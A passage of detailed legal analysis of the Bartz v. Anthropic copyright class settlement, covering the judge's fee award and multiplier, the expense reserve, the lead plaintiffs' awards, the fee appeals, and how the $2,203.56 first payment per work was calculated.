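But percentages do not show how much work the lawyers did. In *Declaration of Professor William B. Rubenstein* (2025), Class Counsel's expert, a Harvard law professor, wrote that comparing percentages without looking at the multiplier gives a court "little insight". He added that comparing multipliers without considering the risks and results of each case was just as unhelpful.

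Martínez-Olguín relied mainly on multipliers from federal courts in California.

| Case | Fund | Multiplier | What else matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook user privacy (2023) | $725 million | 1.99 | The fee was 25% of the fund |
| High-tech employees (2015) | $415 million | 2.5 | The judge had rejected 4.8 as a windfall |
| College athletes (2025) | $1.976 billion | 3.3 or 3.4, according to Class Counsel | The fee was 20% of the fund |
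| *Bartz* award | $1.5 billion | 3.75 | The fee was 6.8% of the fund |
| *Gutierrez v. Wells Fargo* (2015) | $203 million | 5.5 | The lawyers had won a trial and defended two appeals |
| *Bartz* request | $1.5 billion | 6.92 | The case settled before trial |

The Facebook case best explains her decision. (Her order gives the fund as $750 million, but it was $725 million.) The lawyers there received about $181 million, a multiplier of 1.99, which implies a lodestar of about $91 million. Class Counsel in *Bartz* wanted a similar fee for far less work, with a lodestar less than a third as large.

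Class Counsel called the college-athlete settlement "perhaps most analogous" to theirs. Judge Claudia Wilken had awarded $395.2 million in that case and declined to do a lodestar check. At the May hearing, Class Counsel told Martínez-Olguín that the multiplier there had been 3.3 or 3.4, which gave her a reason to award less. She noted in her ruling that this multiplier was in line with her own figure of 3.75.

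The comparison is rough because it depends on what the lawyers told Martínez-Olguín in court. She did not say whether the multiplier of 3.3 or 3.4 included the fees Wilken had also awarded from a separate $600 million fund and from future payments to athletes. If it didn't, the true multiplier was higher.

Martínez-Olguín described a multiplier of 6.92 as "far outside" those that courts in the circuit had accepted for very large funds. That was an overstatement, because the multiplier in *Gutierrez* was 5.5. She had a good reason to treat *Gutierrez* differently, since the lawyers there had gone through a trial and two appeals, but the case does show that 3.75 was not the upper limit.

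Her figure was also slightly generous compared with past cases. She cited a decision in which a court in the same district said that multipliers generally fall between 1 and 4. Rubenstein put the average at about 2 in all class actions and 3.2 in those with large funds, although many of those funds were far smaller than $1.5 billion. He also listed 60 cases with multipliers of 5 or more, but warned that the list was not representative.

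### Risk and speed

Class Counsel's strongest argument for a high fee was the risk that they would earn nothing. They worked without pay from August 2024, and no court had yet found an AI company liable for copyright infringement or certified a class of authors against one. Two days after Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic's pirated library, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta on fair use in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which also involved pirated books. Rubenstein pointed out that Class Counsel had no government investigation to build on and that Anthropic, which was not profitable, might have been unable to pay a large judgment.

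If lawyers are paid only when they win, a multiplier of 3.75 lets them break even at their normal rates by winning 27 percent of such cases, and a multiplier of 6.92 by winning 14 percent. The risk of losing has to be judged from when the lawyers took the case, before they knew about LibGen and PiLiMi, so Alsup's later view that the claim was strong does not settle how risky it was. Even so, a one-in-seven chance of winning seems pessimistic for two leading firms that chose this case over others. But the multiplier is also meant to reward good results, so risk did not have to justify all of it.

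Rubenstein's second argument was about speed. He counted 26,191 hours of work in *Bartz*, apparently including some by the other firms, and compared that with nine class settlements of similar size, in which lawyers had worked between 37,466 and 677,000 hours. The *Bartz* lawyers had recovered about $57,300 per hour, compared with a median of about $16,100 in the other nine cases.

He took this ratio as evidence of remarkable efficiency. But a case with a huge number of identical claims will recover a lot of money per hour of legal work even if its lawyers are not unusually efficient. The ratio is therefore equally consistent with Alsup's explanation that the size of the class drove the recovery.

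Rubenstein's warning about incentives was more convincing. If judges cut fees because lawyers settle quickly, other lawyers may delay settling. At a fixed multiplier of 3.75, Class Counsel would have needed a lodestar of $50 million to earn the $187.5 million they wanted. At their average rate, they would have had to work about 29,000 more hours, which a trial and appeals could have required. The class would have paid for that extra work and risked losing.

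Martínez-Olguín answered that a positive multiplier already rewards a quick settlement, an argument she took from a fee ruling in the Volkswagen emissions litigation. That is true only if judges give efficient lawyers a higher multiplier than slow ones. She probably did, since her multiplier of 3.75 is near the top of the usual range, but she did not say how much of it was for speed. Rubenstein, who was paid a flat fee for his opinion, still considered the lodestar check the "single most valuable tool" for spotting a windfall.

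Class Counsel also argued that Anthropic wanted a low fee to discourage good lawyers from suing it again. Anthropic did have that motive, because the release left it open to future claims, but the motive doesn't affect the hours or the arithmetic.

### What the objectors said about the fee

Martínez-Olguín listed eight people who objected to the fee. Two of them, Robert Sappington and James Sills, assumed that the lawyers wanted the full 25 percent mentioned in the notice. Sappington proposed cutting the fee by 98.8 percent because he thought the payment per book was that far below the maximum penalty, which he gave as $250,000 instead of the correct $150,000. His cut would have reduced a 25 percent fee to $4.5 million, about a sixth of the lawyers' lodestar.

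Pierce Story made the better argument, that the fee was "disconnected from actual workload requirements" and implied excessive hourly rates. Class Counsel replied that the Ninth Circuit favours percentage fees because they align the interests of lawyers and clients. That explains why a percentage can be useful, but it does not justify $5,450 an hour.

The judge overruled all the fee objections "in light of the reduced award". She added that they "lack appreciation for the jurisprudence" on the economics of class actions, and that their main complaint was that the lawyers could have won more money. Both criticisms come almost word for word from Class Counsel's March draft. They don't fit Story's objection, because the judge had just cut the fee by $86 million on essentially the ground he had raised.

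Class Counsel thought the small number of fee objections supported their request. They stressed that the class included universities, large companies and bestselling authors, who could afford to object if they thought the fee was too high. They had also posted Alsup's memorandum on the settlement website. But by their count in March, 90,476 of the roughly 99,000 claims came from authors and 2,379 from publishers. Most of those authors would gain a few hundred dollars at most from a lower fee, so they had little reason to object.

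Bishop also complained that Class Counsel's fee papers left out the memorandum, but she was only partly right. Class Counsel told the judge about the memorandum in the *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys' Fees* and acknowledged that the court had "raised concerns" about the fee. They did not mention that Alsup had thought even $225 million was far too much.

### Instalments and the 10 percent holdback

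Heidi Bond, a former Supreme Court clerk who supported the settlement, was worried about when the lawyers would be paid and about Anthropic's financial prospects. Under the settlement agreement, Class Counsel receive their fee in instalments that match Anthropic's payments into the fund, so they have a stake in whether the company keeps paying.

Alsup had written that the lawyers made a stricter promise at the first approval hearing, to take their fee in step with payments to class members. Martínez-Olguín cited both arrangements without choosing between them. They could produce different results, because money may sit in the fund for months while owners argue over their shares.

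Class Counsel offered to leave 10 percent of their fee, about $10.2 million, unpaid until they file the accounting due after the settlement money is distributed. Judge Martínez-Olguín accepted. Because the fee rests partly on predicted hours, she also required the lawyers to tell her if the value of their actual hours, at 2025 rates, falls below $27,082,963. She can then reduce the fee by up to the amount withheld.

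The holdback is a sensible way to handle payment for future work, but it protects class members better against a modest overestimate than a large one. If the lawyers had stopped work at the $22 million they reported in May, the shortfall from their estimate, multiplied by 3.75, would have been about $19 million, nearly twice the holdback. A gap that large is unlikely because they had already worked another 5,138.5 hours, worth about $3.4 million, between December and mid-March, and they expected to meet or exceed their estimate.

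### Past expenses and the cost reserve

Class Counsel first asked for nearly $2 million in past expenses, according to Daily Journal's *Class counsel request 20% fee in historic $1.5B Anthropic deal* (2025). In March they gave two larger figures within two days: $2,975,197.46 in their fee reply and $2,779,950.26 in their draft order. Martínez-Olguín started from the higher figure when she disallowed the other firms' $340,000.

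She allowed expenses for experts, mediation, legal research, filing fees and similar costs. The lawyers did not ask to be repaid for hotels, meals, or the fees of Rubenstein and another expert who had supported their fee request.

The larger sum was the $18.22 million reserve for future costs. About $15 million was for JND, the settlement administrator, and the rest was for other costs of completing the settlement, such as paying the Special Master. At the May hearing, the judge asked why the lawyers needed a reserve when they could pay the bills and then seek reimbursement. Authors Alliance reported that she seemed sceptical of lawyers spending money outside the court's view. Class Counsel replied that most of the reserve would go to administration and that anything left over would return to the class.

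An objector named Golomski had already challenged the reserve in writing. Class Counsel answered only that JND's budget accounted for most of it, without saying who would check the bills.

Martínez-Olguín allowed the full $18.22 million but forbade any payment from it without her approval. Each request must contain:

- a detailed breakdown of the costs already incurred;
- the reason and purpose for each cost;
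- a sworn or signed statement that the costs were reasonable for administering a settlement, with court decisions or declarations that provide suitable comparisons.

These conditions largely turn the reserve into the reimbursement scheme she had asked about at the hearing. The $18.22 million is now a limit on future claims, and the lawyers must show what they spent before they can recover it. She overruled Golomski's objection, saying the objectors had not shown any expense to be unreasonable, but her conditions address much of the concern about oversight.

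JND's $15 million for administration seems reasonable. It works out at about $25 for each of the 594,945 people to whom JND sent notices, and JND must also process claims, trace missing owners and issue payments. The judge supported the figure by citing a data-breach settlement in which administration cost $23 million, or 20 percent of the fund. The dollar amount is a more useful comparison than the percentage, because administrative costs depend mainly on the number of people and claims.

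Two other objections to the lawyers' fees and expenses had little to do with the amounts billed. Stacy Werner wanted lower fees because the settlement papers did not explain how to file documents electronically. An objector named Smith thought the lawyers should lose their expenses if the Works List contained any errors. The judge did not adopt that standard, which would have been impossible to meet for a list of 482,460 books.

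### Awards for the lead plaintiffs

Class Counsel asked for $50,000 each for the three lead plaintiffs: Charles Graeber and the companies through which Andrea Bartz and Kirk Wallace Johnson hold their rights. Courts often grant such payments, called service awards, because lead plaintiffs do work that benefits the rest of the class. But a large award can create a conflict of interest, since someone who expects $50,000 from a settlement has more reason to support it than an author who expects $3,000.

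The three authors sat for depositions, travelled to San Francisco for several hearings, took part in the settlement negotiations, edited the notice and claim form, and spoke to other authors about the deal. According to Rubenstein, Anthropic sent each of them about 87 document requests and 25 written questions. It also asked them to admit or deny 395 statements, 230 of them addressed to Bartz.

Miller (2026) reported in *Anthropic's historic 1.5bn deal with authors faces questions from US judge* that Martínez-Olguín questioned the amount of the lead plaintiffs' awards at the hearing. Class Counsel pointed to the plaintiffs' work, the visibility of the case and the absence of objections. In their draft order, they had also cited the high-tech employees case, where lead plaintiffs received $80,000 and $120,000.

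She used the same case to explain why $50,000 was too much. The employees in that case had risked serious retaliation at work by suing, and nobody had shown that Bartz, Graeber or Johnson faced anything similar. She found that their work justified $15,000 each.

Her distinction is fair. The authors may have risked their standing with publishers or readers, but Class Counsel would have had to offer evidence of that. But she did not discuss the $125,000 awards in the college-athlete settlement, which Class Counsel had cited in their reply, or explain how she arrived at $15,000. The reduction saved $105,000 in total, or about 22 cents for each listed work.

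Nobody had objected to the awards, although a comment from one class member, Larson, was less supportive than Class Counsel suggested. Class Counsel quoted Larson as saying that the plaintiffs' cases "serve as examples for the class". In a footnote, Martínez-Olguín quoted the rest of the sentence, in which Larson pointed out that ordinary members would receive only $3,000.

Authors Alliance calculated that the lawyers' fee came to about $2,953 an hour, so each lead plaintiff's $15,000 award was worth roughly five hours of the lawyers' time. The comparison is slightly unfair because the hourly figure includes a multiplier that rewards the lawyers for risk. At their average rate before the multiplier, $15,000 would pay for about 19 hours.

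## Appeals, payments and reporting after approval

The deadline to appeal Judge Martínez-Olguín's final judgment of 20 July 2026 was 19 August. According to the *Status Report* that Class Counsel filed on 2 September, no class member or objector appealed in time. The only timely appeals came from law firms that the judge had left out of the fee award.

The settlement agreement does not allow payments to class members until the "Effective Date", which is one business day after the time for appealing runs out or, if somebody has appealed, after the appeals end. Appeals "solely with respect to the Fee Award and/or service awards" do not delay that date. An objector who appealed against the settlement itself could therefore have delayed payments to the whole class, possibly for more than a year.

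Under this formula the settlement took effect on 20 August 2026. Class Counsel wrote in September that both sides agreed the date had passed. The release also took effect then, so class members gave up their claims about three months before the first payments went out. They were partly protected in the meantime because Anthropic had already paid $1.05 billion into the fund, and the judge kept the power to enforce the rest of the agreement in her final order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

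### The law firms' appeals

Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, which had worked with the publishers, filed one appeal. Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard, which had worked with the authors, filed the other. The judge had refused to pay any of them because the court had never appointed them to represent the class. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that the publishers' firms are challenging that exclusion. *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that both appeals concern only the fee part of the judgment.

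The publishers' firms worded their notice more broadly than that. Cader reported that they planned to "focus" on fees but had formally appealed the whole judgment and all the earlier orders it included. The agreement exempts only appeals "solely" about fees or service awards, so someone reading it literally could argue that this appeal should have delayed payment. But the firms had signed the settlement and wanted to be paid for it, so they had little reason to attack it, and neither side argued for a delay. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* also concluded that the appeal would not affect payments.

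According to Writer Beware, Cowan DeBaets said its appeal "does not seek to alter the total amount" of the fee award. Any money it wins would presumably come out of Class Counsel's $101.6 million, at no cost to authors.

The other appeal could cost authors some money. Class Counsel told the judge that Anthropic's last instalment of $450 million would more than cover any reserve the appeals made necessary. That is true, but authors' second payment also comes from that instalment. The three firms had originally hoped for $75 million in total, or about $167 for each claimed work. The possible loss is probably smaller now that Cowan DeBaets has limited its appeal.

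The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have decided either appeal by early December 2026. Appeals there often take a year or more.

### Stacy Werner's late request

Stacy Werner, the lawyer and author who spoke at the May hearing, mailed the court an "Objector's Request to Appeal/Intervene in Appeal". The envelope was postmarked 25 August, six days after the deadline. Class Counsel argued that the document was not a notice of appeal and that any notice she filed later would be too late. They said the judge could deny the request without further briefs.

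Writer Beware called what appears to be the same document an appeal, and said it was filed on 31 August. The class member who filed it was unhappy with the size of the payments, the lawyers' fees and the exclusion of unregistered books. A notice on the docket required her to refile in the proper form, which led the novelist Courtney Milan to warn that payments might be substantially delayed.

The date was a bigger problem for Werner than the form, because courts can sometimes treat an imperfectly labelled document as a notice of appeal. But Class Counsel slightly overstated the problem by claiming that she was too late. Under the federal appeal rules, a judge can extend the deadline for someone who asks within 30 days after it has passed and shows good cause or excusable neglect, so Werner had until 18 September to ask.

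That may explain a caveat in the parties' next filing. PayAuthors reported that when Martínez-Olguín approved changes to the settlement website on 15 September, the parties agreed that the settlement had taken effect, but only on the assumption that no late appeal would go ahead.

It is unclear whether the judge formally ruled on Werner's request. But the administrator began paying class members in November, and Class Counsel is very unlikely to have risked that while an appeal against the settlement itself was pending.

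### When the first payments went out

The agreement called for payment within 28 days of the effective date, which would have been 17 September, but it also let Class Counsel choose a later date. Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic* reports that in August Class Counsel told the textbook authors' association that nobody would be paid until at least the end of the year. The September *Status Report* said the first payments would come sooner, by 15 November.

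A work's owners had to agree on their shares and supply payment details to be in the first round. Hershberger (2026), in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices*, reported trouble with the notices in the week they went out. On 23 October, Class Counsel and Anthropic moved the expected payment date to the week of 23 November. They told the judge that class members kept asking how to use the online portal and how co-owners would divide the money, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026).

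The administrator emailed claimants on 13 November with a list of the works it was about to pay for. They had until 20 November to dispute how the payment for a work was split. A disputed work would wait for a later round, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. A dispute from one owner was enough to stop payment to all the owners of that work.

This last check was useful but flawed. Claimants could submit their disputes only once. Powers complained that the email emphasized disagreement so much that authors might think they had to act to be paid, when those who agreed needed to do nothing. TAA's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Next Steps* (2026) reports that changes owners had submitted between 3 and 13 November were saved but did not yet appear in the portal. An author could therefore have seen a split that a publisher had already changed.

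The administrator sent money in the week of 23 November. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Verge's 26 November report that Courtney Milan had confirmed receiving her payment. Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026) also reported that payments had begun reaching authors that week. Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, was giving writers its share of the settlement for about 400 works that it owned outright, though it could have kept the money.

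The first round must have covered fewer works than the nearly 450,000 Faisal reported, though the exact number is less clear. Faisal said all of those works had undisputed splits, but in the *Status Report* that figure is the total number of claimed works, including those still in dispute.

### Where $2,203.56 comes from

The *Status Report* put the first payment at about $2,203.56 per work. Class Counsel calculated this from the balance they expected in mid-November, made up of Anthropic's first three instalments and about $33 million in interest.

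| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected balance | $1,083,000,000.00 |
| Less 70 percent of Class Counsel's fee | $71,092,777.70 |
| Less past expenses | $2,635,197.46 |
| Less lead plaintiffs' awards | $45,000.00 |
| Less reserve for future costs | $18,220,000.00 |
| Left for class members | $991,007,024.84 |
| Per work, for 449,731 claimed works | $2,203.56 |

Anthropic had paid 70 percent of the $1.5 billion, so Class Counsel deducted 70 percent of their fee. They receive only about $64 million of that for now because of the 10 percent holdback. The past expenses, the lead plaintiffs' awards and the whole cost reserve came out of the first payment, so only 30 percent of the fee is left to deduct from the second.

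The calculation sets aside $2,203.56 for every claimed work, including those whose owners are still in dispute. Disputes therefore delay payment without shifting money to authors who settled sooner. The figure could still change slightly with interest or late claims. A small number of people had asked to claim after the deadline, and Class Counsel planned to send their requests to the judge. Every 1,000 additional works would lower the first payment by about $5.

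The $2,203.56 payment is one of two, which together should give authors slightly more than the $3,000 that the settlement had advertised. The class notice from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave $3,000 as an approximate figure before costs, fees and expenses, so authors might have expected to receive less.

| Calculation | Amount per work |
|---|---|
| $1.5 billion divided among all 482,460 listed works | $3,109 |
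| After all deductions | $2,855 |
| Divided among only the 449,731 claimed works | $3,063 |
| With the $33 million in interest | $3,136 |

Fees and other costs reduce the payment for each work by about $254. Nobody claimed 32,729 of the works, so dividing the money among the rest adds $208 per work, and interest adds $73.

The second payment should therefore be about $933 per work, plus interest on the last instalment and anything left over from the cost reserve. It would be lower if the court set money aside for the fee appeals. An author who splits the payments equally with a publisher would receive about $1,102 in the first round and $466 in the second, or $1,568 in total.

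In July, Milan had made a similar calculation, published by Writer Beware, and got $3,127.28 per work. She used the April count of 440,490 claimed works and left out interest. Counting the later claims lowers her figure by about $64, but adding interest raises it by more than that.

### The last $450 million

Anthropic's IPO brought the deadline for its last instalment forward by about nine months, from 25 September 2027 to around 19 December 2026. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). Faisal reported that the shares began trading on 19 November, after which Anthropic had 30 days to pay.

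That is the deadline for Anthropic to pay into the fund, not for the administrator to pay authors. By early December, no date had been announced for the second round. The Authors Guild expected the money to go out quickly after the deposit, Faisal reported, but warned that disputes over out-of-print books were delaying some payments.

### The final accounting

Martínez-Olguín ordered both sides to file an accounting within 21 days after the distribution is substantially complete. The district's standard guidance requires figures such as the average and median payments, the largest and smallest payments, the value of uncashed checks and the cost of administration. Unlike the number of claimed works, the median could show what a typical claimant received. But the guidance does not require separate figures for authors and publishers, so the accounting may not show how much each group received.

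The judge added her own requirement that the accounting discuss any "significant or recurring concerns" that class members have raised with the administrator or the lawyers since final approval. It must also cover any other problems in running the settlement and explain how they were resolved. Complaints about the portal and publishers' percentages fit that description.

The requirement gives Class Counsel and the administrator a reason to deal with complaints before they have to report on them. Its main weakness is that the lawyers will help report on their own work. The judge can compare their report with the letters from individual authors that TAA sent her in October along with its own.

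The accounting will probably come too late to help an author whose claim runs into a problem this winter. It cannot be due until most of the money has been paid, and in mid-November TAA reported that the Special Master's procedure for deciding disputes was still not final. Some uncashed shares may not pass to co-owners until January 2028. The order does not specify how much of this must be finished before the distribution counts as substantially complete, and the parties can ask for more time for a good reason.

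The lawyers' estimate of their hours runs to February 2027, so a late accounting would make it easier to check. If they file after that date, the judge can compare the estimate with the hours they recorded before deciding whether to cut the withheld part of the fee. Time spent on disputes and complaints presumably counts towards the total, so the lawyers would be less likely to fall short of their estimate if the distribution went badly.
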